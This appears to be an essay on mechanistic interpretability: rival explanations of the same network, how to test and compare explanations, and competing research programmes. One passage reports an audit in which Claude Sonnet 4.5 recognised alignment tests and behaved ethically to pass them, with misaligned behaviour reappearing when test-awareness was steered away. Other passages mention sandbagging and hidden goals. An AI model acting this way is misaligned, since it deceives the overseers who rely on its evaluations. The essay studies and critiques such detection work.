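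A feature is parasitic only if its two directions are causally unrelated in the model's normal operation. Sutter and colleagues say that this is hard to define, and offer conditions that they think are usually sufficient. One of these conditions relies on knowledge of the subject. We know that gender does not determine number in English, so the agreement example is easy to dismiss. A similar result about a model's plans or beliefs would be harder to dismiss, because nobody has equally reliable knowledge of how those work.

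### Which neurons turn Scar into Simba?

In 2026 the company Goodfire described an experiment with Qwen3-32B, a language model that correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba". Removing 18 randomly chosen neurons had little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many of the neurons in such a group are needed, and whether other neurons could do the same job.

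He studied smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, so he could test every one. His questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" He replaced the activations of the 12 neurons with their activations on a question that asked only for the first step, where the answer is Simba. He counted the two-step question as flipped if the model then preferred the intermediate answer to the final one.

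| Model | Chains flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the *Lion King* chain | Flipped chains in which two subsets with no neuron in common each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Random groups never flipped an answer. Separate sufficient subsets were more common when the model was initially less confident, but Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data.

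These subsets are not necessarily rival explanations. The effect of a subset was usually close to a scaled-down sum of its neurons' individual effects. If twelve people are pushing a car and any five of them can move it, many different teams would be enough, but the explanation of why the car moves is the same for all of them. The result does rule out the claim that a particular set of neurons is the indispensable mechanism.

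Another of his experiments is more worrying. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Yet replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. Their activations hardly varied between questions, so there was no sign that they carried information about Paris or Stockholm. Someone who had compared them only with random neurons could have labelled them "capital city neurons". This is a pilot study of small models, and its claims about uniqueness concern only the 12 neurons selected in each case.

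### Explanations as statistical estimates

Yavuz's two comparisons test different alternatives to the researcher's explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes testing such alternatives systematically. It treats an explanation as an estimate, like a population's average height inferred from a sample, so the explanation needs a margin of error and a test against chance.

To set up the problem, researchers have to choose three things: a set of questions about the network, with weights μ for how much each question matters; a class of allowed explanations; and a measure *D* of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation *e* is then

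*L*(*e*) = the average over questions *q*, weighted by μ, of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. If the only questions are whether the light is on for each setting of the switches, the not-both and only-one procedures both have zero error. Adding questions about deleted units or swapped states can distinguish them. Removing questions can never reduce the number of perfect explanations, because any explanation with zero error on all the questions also has zero error on the remaining ones.

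The test against chance uses a *null model*, a version of the network that lacks whatever the researcher claims to have found. Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained network more accurately than from any of 20 randomised copies. If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 21 chance of coming first, or just under 5%. Researchers can also randomise only one part of the network, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained copy, depending on which alternative explanation they want to rule out.

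Such a test cannot distinguish between the two XOR procedures, since the network would easily outperform a randomised copy under either one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies two causes of this problem. If many flexible explanations fit the same data, researchers should restrict the class of allowed explanations. If the network contains several mechanisms that each suffice, they should ask more questions, especially about targeted interventions. If several explanations still remain, they should report all of them, not just the one their method produced.

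### Matrices or cosets?

In the best-known case of two research teams reading the same network differently, the network learned to combine the operations in a mathematical *group*. A group is a collection of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the six ways to pick up an equilateral triangle and put it back in its outline. Doing any two of these in a row has the same result as doing one of the six, so a network that learns to combine them has 36 ordered pairs to learn.

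There are at least two ways to combine two operations. One uses *representation theory* to write each operation as a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. Another sorts the operations into equal-sized blocks called *cosets*. One block contains the two operations that move corner 1 to corner 2, and another contains the two that move corner 2 to corner 3. An operation from the first block followed by one from the second moves corner 1 to corner 3. Tracking another corner in the same way determines which of the six operations the combination is.

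In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained networks trained on such tasks through representation theory, and in 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues explained them through cosets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recount in *Evaluating Explanations* that both explanations of the same model appeared valid, but their mechanisms were inconsistent. The good fit of both is unsurprising, because we can work out where each corner goes from a matrix and can also recover the matrix from where the corners go. The explanations conflict over the steps in between, such as whether a unit's activation reflects a number in a matrix or membership of a block.

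Later in 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and others sought an account that unified the two, and tested it with a *compact proof*. In this method, a computer program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. Without an explanation, the program has to try every case. That is easy for 36 products, but the group of all orderings of five objects has 120 members and therefore 14,400 products. A good explanation lets the program skip most of this work and still guarantee a high accuracy.

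A compact proof is a demanding test of an explanation, because a vague or mistaken one will rarely shorten the calculation. But two different explanations could both lead to short proofs, since a proof certifies the network's accuracy, not that the explanation is the only one. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

### When two readings count as the same

Physicists can describe a pendulum in terms of forces, using Newton's laws, or energies, using Lagrange's equations, and both descriptions can be correct. Some rival readings of a network might be compatible in the same way.

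In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate equivalence, they create variants of each network by changing parts that do not matter to the task. They check whether the activations of one network's variants are more similar to each other than to those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, these two similarities should not differ systematically.

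They tested this on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. They then compared networks on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks with the same procedure scored high, networks with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and sorting networks compared with counting networks averaged 0.01. They also tested real language models, which had to work out who received a drink in sentences about two people. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the GPT-2 and Pythia families, and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

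The method can therefore show that two networks probably work the same way before anyone knows how they work. But it does not make most of the XOR explanations equivalent. For example, a network containing only *h*₁ and *h*₂ implements the not-both procedure but not the only-one procedure, so the two procedures are not equivalent by Sun and Toneva's definition. The comparison also depends on a chosen level of detail and on using linear maps to measure similarity between activations, so it includes assumptions about encoding.

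### Choosing the better explanation

Scientists often have to choose between theories that fit the same data, and they do not choose at random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect the qualities that philosophers have recommended for this purpose into an *explanatory virtues framework*. They consider three especially important: simplicity; fruitfulness, meaning success with data nobody had when the explanation was made; and being hard to vary. They define the last with a score,

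*hv*(*E*) = log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

where *P*(data | *E*) is the probability of the observed data if the explanation *E* is true, and *k*(*E*) measures its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it improves this score. Sparse autoencoders may do badly here, because researchers can enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason, and some latents hardly affect the model's output. Circuit diagrams usually lack another virtue, unification, since researchers tend to explain each task separately.

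Researchers can use the framework to say what is wrong with an explanation, but often they can't use it to choose a single best one. For example, if we count "and", "or" and "not" as one step each, the not-both procedure takes four steps and the only-one procedure takes five. If we count "and not" as a single step, both take three. Even if everyone agreed on how to count, Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

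The simplest explanation may also not be the true one. For the four-unit network, the simplest explanation mentions only two of the units, and it is false as an account of how the whole network works. Training may not remove redundant parts, so a preference for simple explanations needs evidence that the networks themselves are simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that no list of virtues can prove an explanation true.

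### Would success be a miracle?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least approximately true. This *no-miracles argument* is a defence of scientific realism, the view that successful theories describe real things, including unobservable ones. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it to defend realism about the features in a network. If an explanation that mentions a carry feature keeps making correct predictions, the best reason for its success would be that the network has that feature.

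Non-uniqueness weakens this argument. If two incompatible explanations are equally successful, at least one is successful without being true, so we cannot tell from success alone which to believe. Parasite features suggest a further problem. The map linking carrying to the tens digit succeeded because researchers trained it to, and that training explains its success whether or not the network has a carry feature.

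The realist still has two good replies. First, Putnam's argument is strongest for new predictions, and an explanation that also predicts the results of unfamiliar interventions has passed a test that many rivals would fail. The carry feature failed when Sutter and colleagues looked beyond the swaps used to find it. Second, a realist can believe only what the successful explanations have in common. John Worrall defended this position, *structural realism*, for physics, where scientists often keep equations after abandoning the entities behind them. For the triangle network, this would mean believing that the network respects the structure of the group and suspending judgement about matrices and cosets. Few AI researchers seem to have taken this view explicitly. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, found it in none of the five papers he classified, though that is a tiny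 sample.

### Prediction or understanding?

When rival explanations agree about a case, choosing the wrong one does little harm to predictions about it. Someone who believes that the four-unit network uses only the not-both procedure will still predict the light correctly every time. Méloux and colleagues accept that a pragmatist could be satisfied with an explanation that isn't unique, as long as it is useful for prediction or control.

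Someone who relies on an explanation outside those cases makes worse predictions. They would expect the network to fail without *h*₁ and *h*₂, but it would still work. This matters when removing a dangerous ability from a model, because deleting one sufficient circuit may leave another in place.

The harm to understanding is greater on accounts that require a correct explanation. By Khalifa's standard, a researcher cannot claim to know how a network computes XOR if her evidence fits thousands of alternatives equally well. De Regt's view is less strict, because two groups could use different theories to reason skilfully about the same network, though only on questions that their theories answer correctly.

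Finding a second explanation can also improve understanding. Someone who has found both circuits in the four-unit network knows more about it than someone who has found only one. For example, they know why deleting either circuit leaves the light working.

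## How do researchers proceed without an agreed theory?

When two interpretations of a network pass the same tests, researchers can accept both or keep looking for the right one. Barez and colleagues list this choice among the field's open problems, along with the more basic question of what it means to understand a network mechanistically. Researchers have carried on without settling either question. They have different ideas of what makes a result worth having, so they run different experiments.

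### How much is unsettled

Barez and colleagues list four core hypotheses behind current methods. Two are the linear representation and superposition hypotheses. The third, the *privileged access hypothesis*, is that a language model prompted in the right way can report things about its own computation that nobody could reliably work out from its behaviour. The fourth, the *universality hypothesis*, is that networks trained separately on similar tasks come to work in similar ways.

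Each hypothesis holds in some settings and fails in others. For example, models sometimes detect a concept that researchers inserted into their activations, which supports privileged access. But in another study, models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how randomly they choose words) no better than they predicted other models' temperatures.

Labels also depend on human choices. Someone who calls a feature a "borzoi detector" has chosen to describe it at the level of dog breed, and another researcher might have called it a long-nose detector. Barez and colleagues offer no rule for choosing between such labels, but they propose a common set of tests, because researchers currently judge autoencoders, circuits and steering vectors by different measures even when they use all three for the same purpose.

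| Dimension | Question | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of interventions? | The correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | The share of prompts on which changing them has a noticeable effect |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
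| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance without the parts, and with only the parts |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | How much better they predict the model with it than without it |

For causal validity, let *M* be the network's performance. The scores for a set of parts *S* are

necessity = 1 − *M*(without *S*) / *M*(whole network)

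sufficiency = *M*(only *S*) / *M*(whole network)

In the four-unit network for the hall light, the units *h*₁ and *h*₂ get all four switch settings right on their own, so their sufficiency is 1. The network also gets all four right without them, so their necessity is 0. The other pair, *h*₃ and *h*₄, has the same scores. These scores correctly describe a network with a spare circuit, but a researcher can't use them to decide which pair to call the mechanism.

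The method in the last row comes closest to measuring understanding. If people predict a model's answers correctly 60% of the time without an explanation and 75% of the time with it, the explanation improves their accuracy by 15 percentage points. Such studies are expensive, and the results depend on who takes part, since an explanation that is clear to a specialist may be unclear to a doctor. Barez and colleagues also admit that their metrics are not the only correct ones and that the thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis.

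### Working on measurable tasks

In December 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks researchers to tie their work to a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a longer-term goal. It also advises them to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or training a probe, and to invent new ones only when those fail.

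The team had learned this partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 making them copy activations more accurately for a given sparsity, and it succeeded, but nobody could say what a smaller error meant for the intended uses. The team learned more from a practical test, which showed that it had been largely wrong to predict that a probe built on a few latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. It concluded that autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and less useful once researchers know what they want to study.

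Its main example is an audit at Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The usual way to do this is to record the activations for two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the situation looks like a test, and subtract one set from the other:

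*v* = *h*(test) − *h*(no test)

During the audit, the researchers subtracted the vector from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening in the model, but they still found that a reassuring result was misleading.

This is a good case for the predictive reading, but the measurement is only that subtracting *v* raises the rate from 0% to 8%. Saying that the model misbehaves 8% of the time when it does not suspect a test is an interpretation, which assumes that *v* represents the suspicion and that subtracting it changes nothing else relevant. A vector that made the model careless would also raise the rate, and Google DeepMind's team calls the risk of such side effects a core difficulty. The steering also only partly removed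 the model's awareness of being tested, so 8% may not be the right figure even if both assumptions hold.

Researchers could subtract random vectors of the same length as a comparison. If the rate of misbehavior stayed at 0%, they could rule out the idea that any disturbance causes it. To rule out carelessness, they would need a test that separates a careless model from an unsuspecting one, and designing that test would require some idea of how the two differ.

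A proxy can also stop tracking its goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception. The team sensibly advises researchers to keep looking for ways in which doing well on the task could fail to advance the goal. But researchers cannot detect this failure from the task score. They have to judge it from their view of what deception is and what form it might take in a later model.

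Another worry is that researchers will settle for good scores instead of understanding. The team replies that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams tried to discover it. Because the trainers knew the goal, they could tell which teams were right. But when a model acquires a goal nobody intended, researchers have no known answer to check against, so the study's value depends on how closely the planted goal resembles an unintended one.

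### Aiming for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the aim that Google DeepMind's team gave up, which is to fully understand how neural networks work. He says that researchers have made plenty of progress towards circuits that are both simple and rigorously faithful. His own recent work is on circuit sparsity, in which networks are trained so that most of their weights are zero. If a unit has 1,000 possible inputs but only five nonzero weights, a person can examine all five.

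One argument for this aim is that partial knowledge of a model cannot rule anything out. A circuit may show how a model refuses a dangerous request without showing whether anything else in the model could override the refusal. Until researchers have a complete account of the model, they need to state the limits of such results. Barez and colleagues recommend doing this, for example by reporting that no deception circuit was found among the parts with the top 10% of importance scores.

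Gao also argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out why a model behaves as it does. For instance, a model that fails an exam may lack the ability or may be hiding it. The exam results could be identical, but its developers would want to respond differently in each case.

Google DeepMind's team doubts that a full account of how models work is within reach. Autoencoders still have significant error, with no sign that it will go away. Models partly compensate when researchers delete a component, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Newer systems also work in many steps and use outside tools, which adds to what researchers must explain. Networks designed to be interpretable avoid some of these problems, but the team sees no sign that they will become cheap enough to replace the largest models.

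The team does not want ambitious work to stop. It calls such work one bet among several and wants to judge it by its results on practical tasks. Gao's side could reasonably object that this standard favours work that produces practical results soon. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition has few practical uses, but it is among the most complete explanations of a trained network.

Barez and colleagues rate ambitious work low on scalability and high on robustness to deceptive models. They rate pragmatic work high on scalability and medium on robustness. These ratings are their judgements, and no experiment has compared the two programmes directly.

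The non-uniqueness results also raise the question of what a full account would be. For the four-unit network, we can list every unit and connection and use the list to predict the effect of every possible intervention. For a network with billions of weights, such a list would be complete but useless to a person. The ambitious programme needs a description that is much shorter than the network and loses little that matters. It is an open question whether such a description exists, and this question is behind Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle of explanatory optimism.

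### Observation before measurement

In their March 2024 note *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that young sciences are often qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. One of their examples is the discovery of cells, a qualitative result that many decades later allowed doctors to count white blood cells in cancer research. The other is spectral lines, the bright or dark lines in the light from a chemical element. They say this work became properly quantitative only when Niels Bohr saw that the lines gave insight into the electrons in an atom.

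The history of spectral lines supports them in one respect and complicates the story in another. In 1860, Robert Bunsen and Gustav Kirchhoff discovered the element caesium from two blue lines in the spectrum of mineral water, without knowing why elements have lines. In 1885, Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible lines, in nanometres:

λ = 364.6 × *n*² / (*n*² − 4)

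For *n* = 3 this gives 656.3, the red line, and for *n* = 4 it gives 486.1, the blue-green line. Bohr explained the formula only in 1913. By then, chemists and physicists had used spectra for more than fifty years, first to identify elements and then to make exact predictions, without an accepted theory of what the lines stood for.

This is encouraging for people who study feature maps without a theory, but Bunsen and Kirchhoff could burn a purified sample of a known element and see which lines appeared. Nobody can prepare a pure sample of "deception" and look at the activations it produces. Researchers can come closest by planting something known, such as a hidden goal in a model or a structure in artificial activations.

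Qualitative work is also easy to get wrong in this field. The latent for "Stark" in a random network looked as meaningful as many latents in trained ones, and Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often show carefully selected examples and leave out failures. Olah and Jermyn's argument is therefore a good reason to look at networks before anyone knows what to measure, but a weaker reason to believe what a striking example seems to show, at least until someone has repeated the analysis on a randomised network.

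### A mathematics of learning

Jamie Simon and colleagues hope, in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, that a theory of how networks learn might justify some of the assumptions that researchers now make without proof. They call this future theory *learning mechanics* and expect it to relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics does to biology. They point out that nothing about training is hidden, since researchers choose the data and the learning rule and can record every weight. The theory is hard to develop because these simple ingredients interact in very complicated ways.

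Their examples include a result that engineers already use. The learning rate is the size of the steps by which training changes the weights, and the best value used to depend on the size of the network. Theorists wrote it as

η = η₀ × width^*c*

and worked out which exponents *c* let a network keep learning new features as it becomes very wide. If *c* is −1, for example, a network four times as wide needs a quarter of the learning rate. Engineers can therefore find a good η₀ on a small, cheap network and use it for a large one.

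Simon and colleagues want a theory that derives its working assumptions from the training process and identifies where they fail. In interpretability, such a theory might show when training leads a network to store a concept as a direction. The linear representation hypothesis would then be a derived result with known limits, much as Feynman diagrams gained a theoretical basis from Dyson's derivation.

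The theory might also explain how far findings carry over from one network to another. Researchers have reported that as language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models. If networks do converge, a feature found in one would be some evidence about the features in others. But a 2026 study found that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

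Learning mechanics would still leave much of the interpretive work undone. It mainly aims to predict coarse statistics, such as how a network's performance changes with its size, and Simon and colleagues say it should sacrifice detail for insight. Even with a proof that networks store concepts as directions, researchers would still have to find out which direction stands for praise and which for cheerful adjectives. Learning mechanics could settle questions about encoding, one of the three levels of interpretive theory distinguished at the beginning, but it would leave open what gives a state its content.

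### A theory borrowed from neuroscience

Some researchers have borrowed a theory from another field. According to global workspace theory, most processing in the brain is automatic and unconscious, but a small part of the information enters a shared workspace, where it becomes available for speech, planning and deliberate reasoning. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a well-known version of the theory. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) argues that something with the same function has emerged in language models.

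Their instrument, the *Jacobian lens*, is easiest to understand by comparison with an older one. The *logit lens* takes the activations *h* at a middle layer and applies the model's last step to them straight away:

scores = *W*ₒᵤₜ*h*

The result is a score for every possible next word, as if the model had stopped at that layer. But a middle layer may store information in a format that the last step cannot read. The Jacobian lens instead measures how activations affect what the model eventually writes, and, as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, it averages this effect over many contexts. (A Jacobian is a table of rates of change.)

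Suppose that moving the activations by 0.1 along some direction raises the score for "France" by 0.3 in one text, 0.1 in another and 0.2 in a third. On average, the score rises by 2 per unit moved. If the direction has little effect on other words, it is a good candidate for representing "France", even in a text where the model never writes the word. Gurnee and colleagues describe such states as ones the model is poised to put into words, and call the whole set the *J-space*.

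The researchers then tested for five functional properties of a workspace. They report that a model can state what is in its J-space, deliberately bring a concept into it, and use it for the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. The model can also use the contents for many purposes. In Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active there, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. But most of what the model does, such as using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

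We can state these results without mentioning a workspace. Certain directions have a consistent average effect on later words, and blocking them harms complex reasoning much more than ordinary conversation. A researcher could use these findings to predict the effects of further interventions, whatever she thinks about the brain.

The theory was most useful as a source of experiments. Researchers with only the lens would have had little reason to test for these five properties together. They can also use the theory to choose what to test next. For example, under the theory, items in the brain compete for a workspace of limited capacity, so researchers can check whether concepts in the J-space do the same. The name "workspace" goes beyond the measurements because it implies that the five properties belong to a single system, organised like the workspace the theory proposes for the brain.

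Some of the five results are more surprising than others. The lens selects states by their effect on later words, so it is unsurprising that the model can report them. Selecting them this way does not guarantee that they also play a role in silent reasoning, so that result is better evidence for the comparison with a workspace. The lens is less informative about any single text, because a direction with a large average effect may have no effect in that text.

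Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including two developers of global workspace theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say they exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in May and June, while the report was still changing, partly in response. This probably improved the experiments, since the people who know a theory best can say what it predicts. It also makes them less independent as judges than critics who saw only the finished paper. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the theory is right about humans, and one who rejects it could accept every measurement without agreeing that Claude has a "global workspace". Even someone who accepts that term need not agree that Claude is conscious, because some philosophers deny that making information widely available is enough for experience.

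### Making the assumptions explicit

Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers need philosophers to examine terms such as "introspection", "feature" and "deception". Introspection is one of their best examples. Early studies measured only whether a model's statements about itself were accurate. But models are trained on a great deal of text about language models, so a model could describe itself accurately from that general knowledge, without introspecting.

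The philosopher Robert Long proposed experiments that would control for this, then helped researchers run one. They counted a model as having privileged access only if it predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs. Later, Lindsey inserted concepts into a model's activations to see whether it would notice. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald replied that the results established only that the model noticed a change, which is different from knowing which concept had appeared. Both distinctions changed what counted as a successful experiment.

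The word "deception" raises a similar problem. Philosophers usually define it as intentionally causing a false belief, which a model does not do when it writes a novel or makes an honest mistake. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides a model's ability to write malware from regulators, another withholds public figures' home addresses, and the third declines to diagnose a sharp chest pain and sends the user to emergency care. A detector for withheld information might flag all three, but only the first is a good candidate for removal. Engineers have to decide what the detector should look for, and they cannot use its accuracy to judge whether they chose well.

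Their doubts about a single correct decomposition also apply to autoencoders. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several finer ones. Williams and colleagues think this need not be a defect, because different lists of features may suit different purposes, such as controlling a model's output or explaining how it generalises. The "coffee" label on the "coffin" latent would still be a mistake, because it leads to false predictions whatever the purpose.

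Williams and colleagues answer six objections to their proposal. One is that armchair reasoning is useless. They reply that many philosophers now work closely with experiments, and that some have replicated them. They concede that many philosophers still lack the relevant expertise, and say that philosophers are responsible for fixing this. Another objection is that researchers could do the philosophy themselves. Williams and colleagues agree that researchers can contribute, but warn that without training they may reinvent old distinctions.

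Some sceptics ask for proof that philosophy has ever helped. Williams and colleagues point to causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, which draws on philosophical work about causation. Others object that researchers already use philosophy, and Williams and colleagues reply that such cases are still exceptions. They respond to the complaint that the proposal is vague by suggesting joint supervision of students, philosophers in residence at laboratories and shared workshops.

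Causal abstraction is a persuasive example because researchers use it to run tests they could not have described as precisely without it. The other cases show that philosophers influenced the work, but not that researchers would have missed the same problems without them. Philosophers disagree about what gives a state its content, so more philosophy may not bring the field closer to an accepted theory, but it can still make disagreements easier to test. If one team states that it assumes each concept has a single direction, another can look for a concept that needs two, as researchers did with the days of the week.
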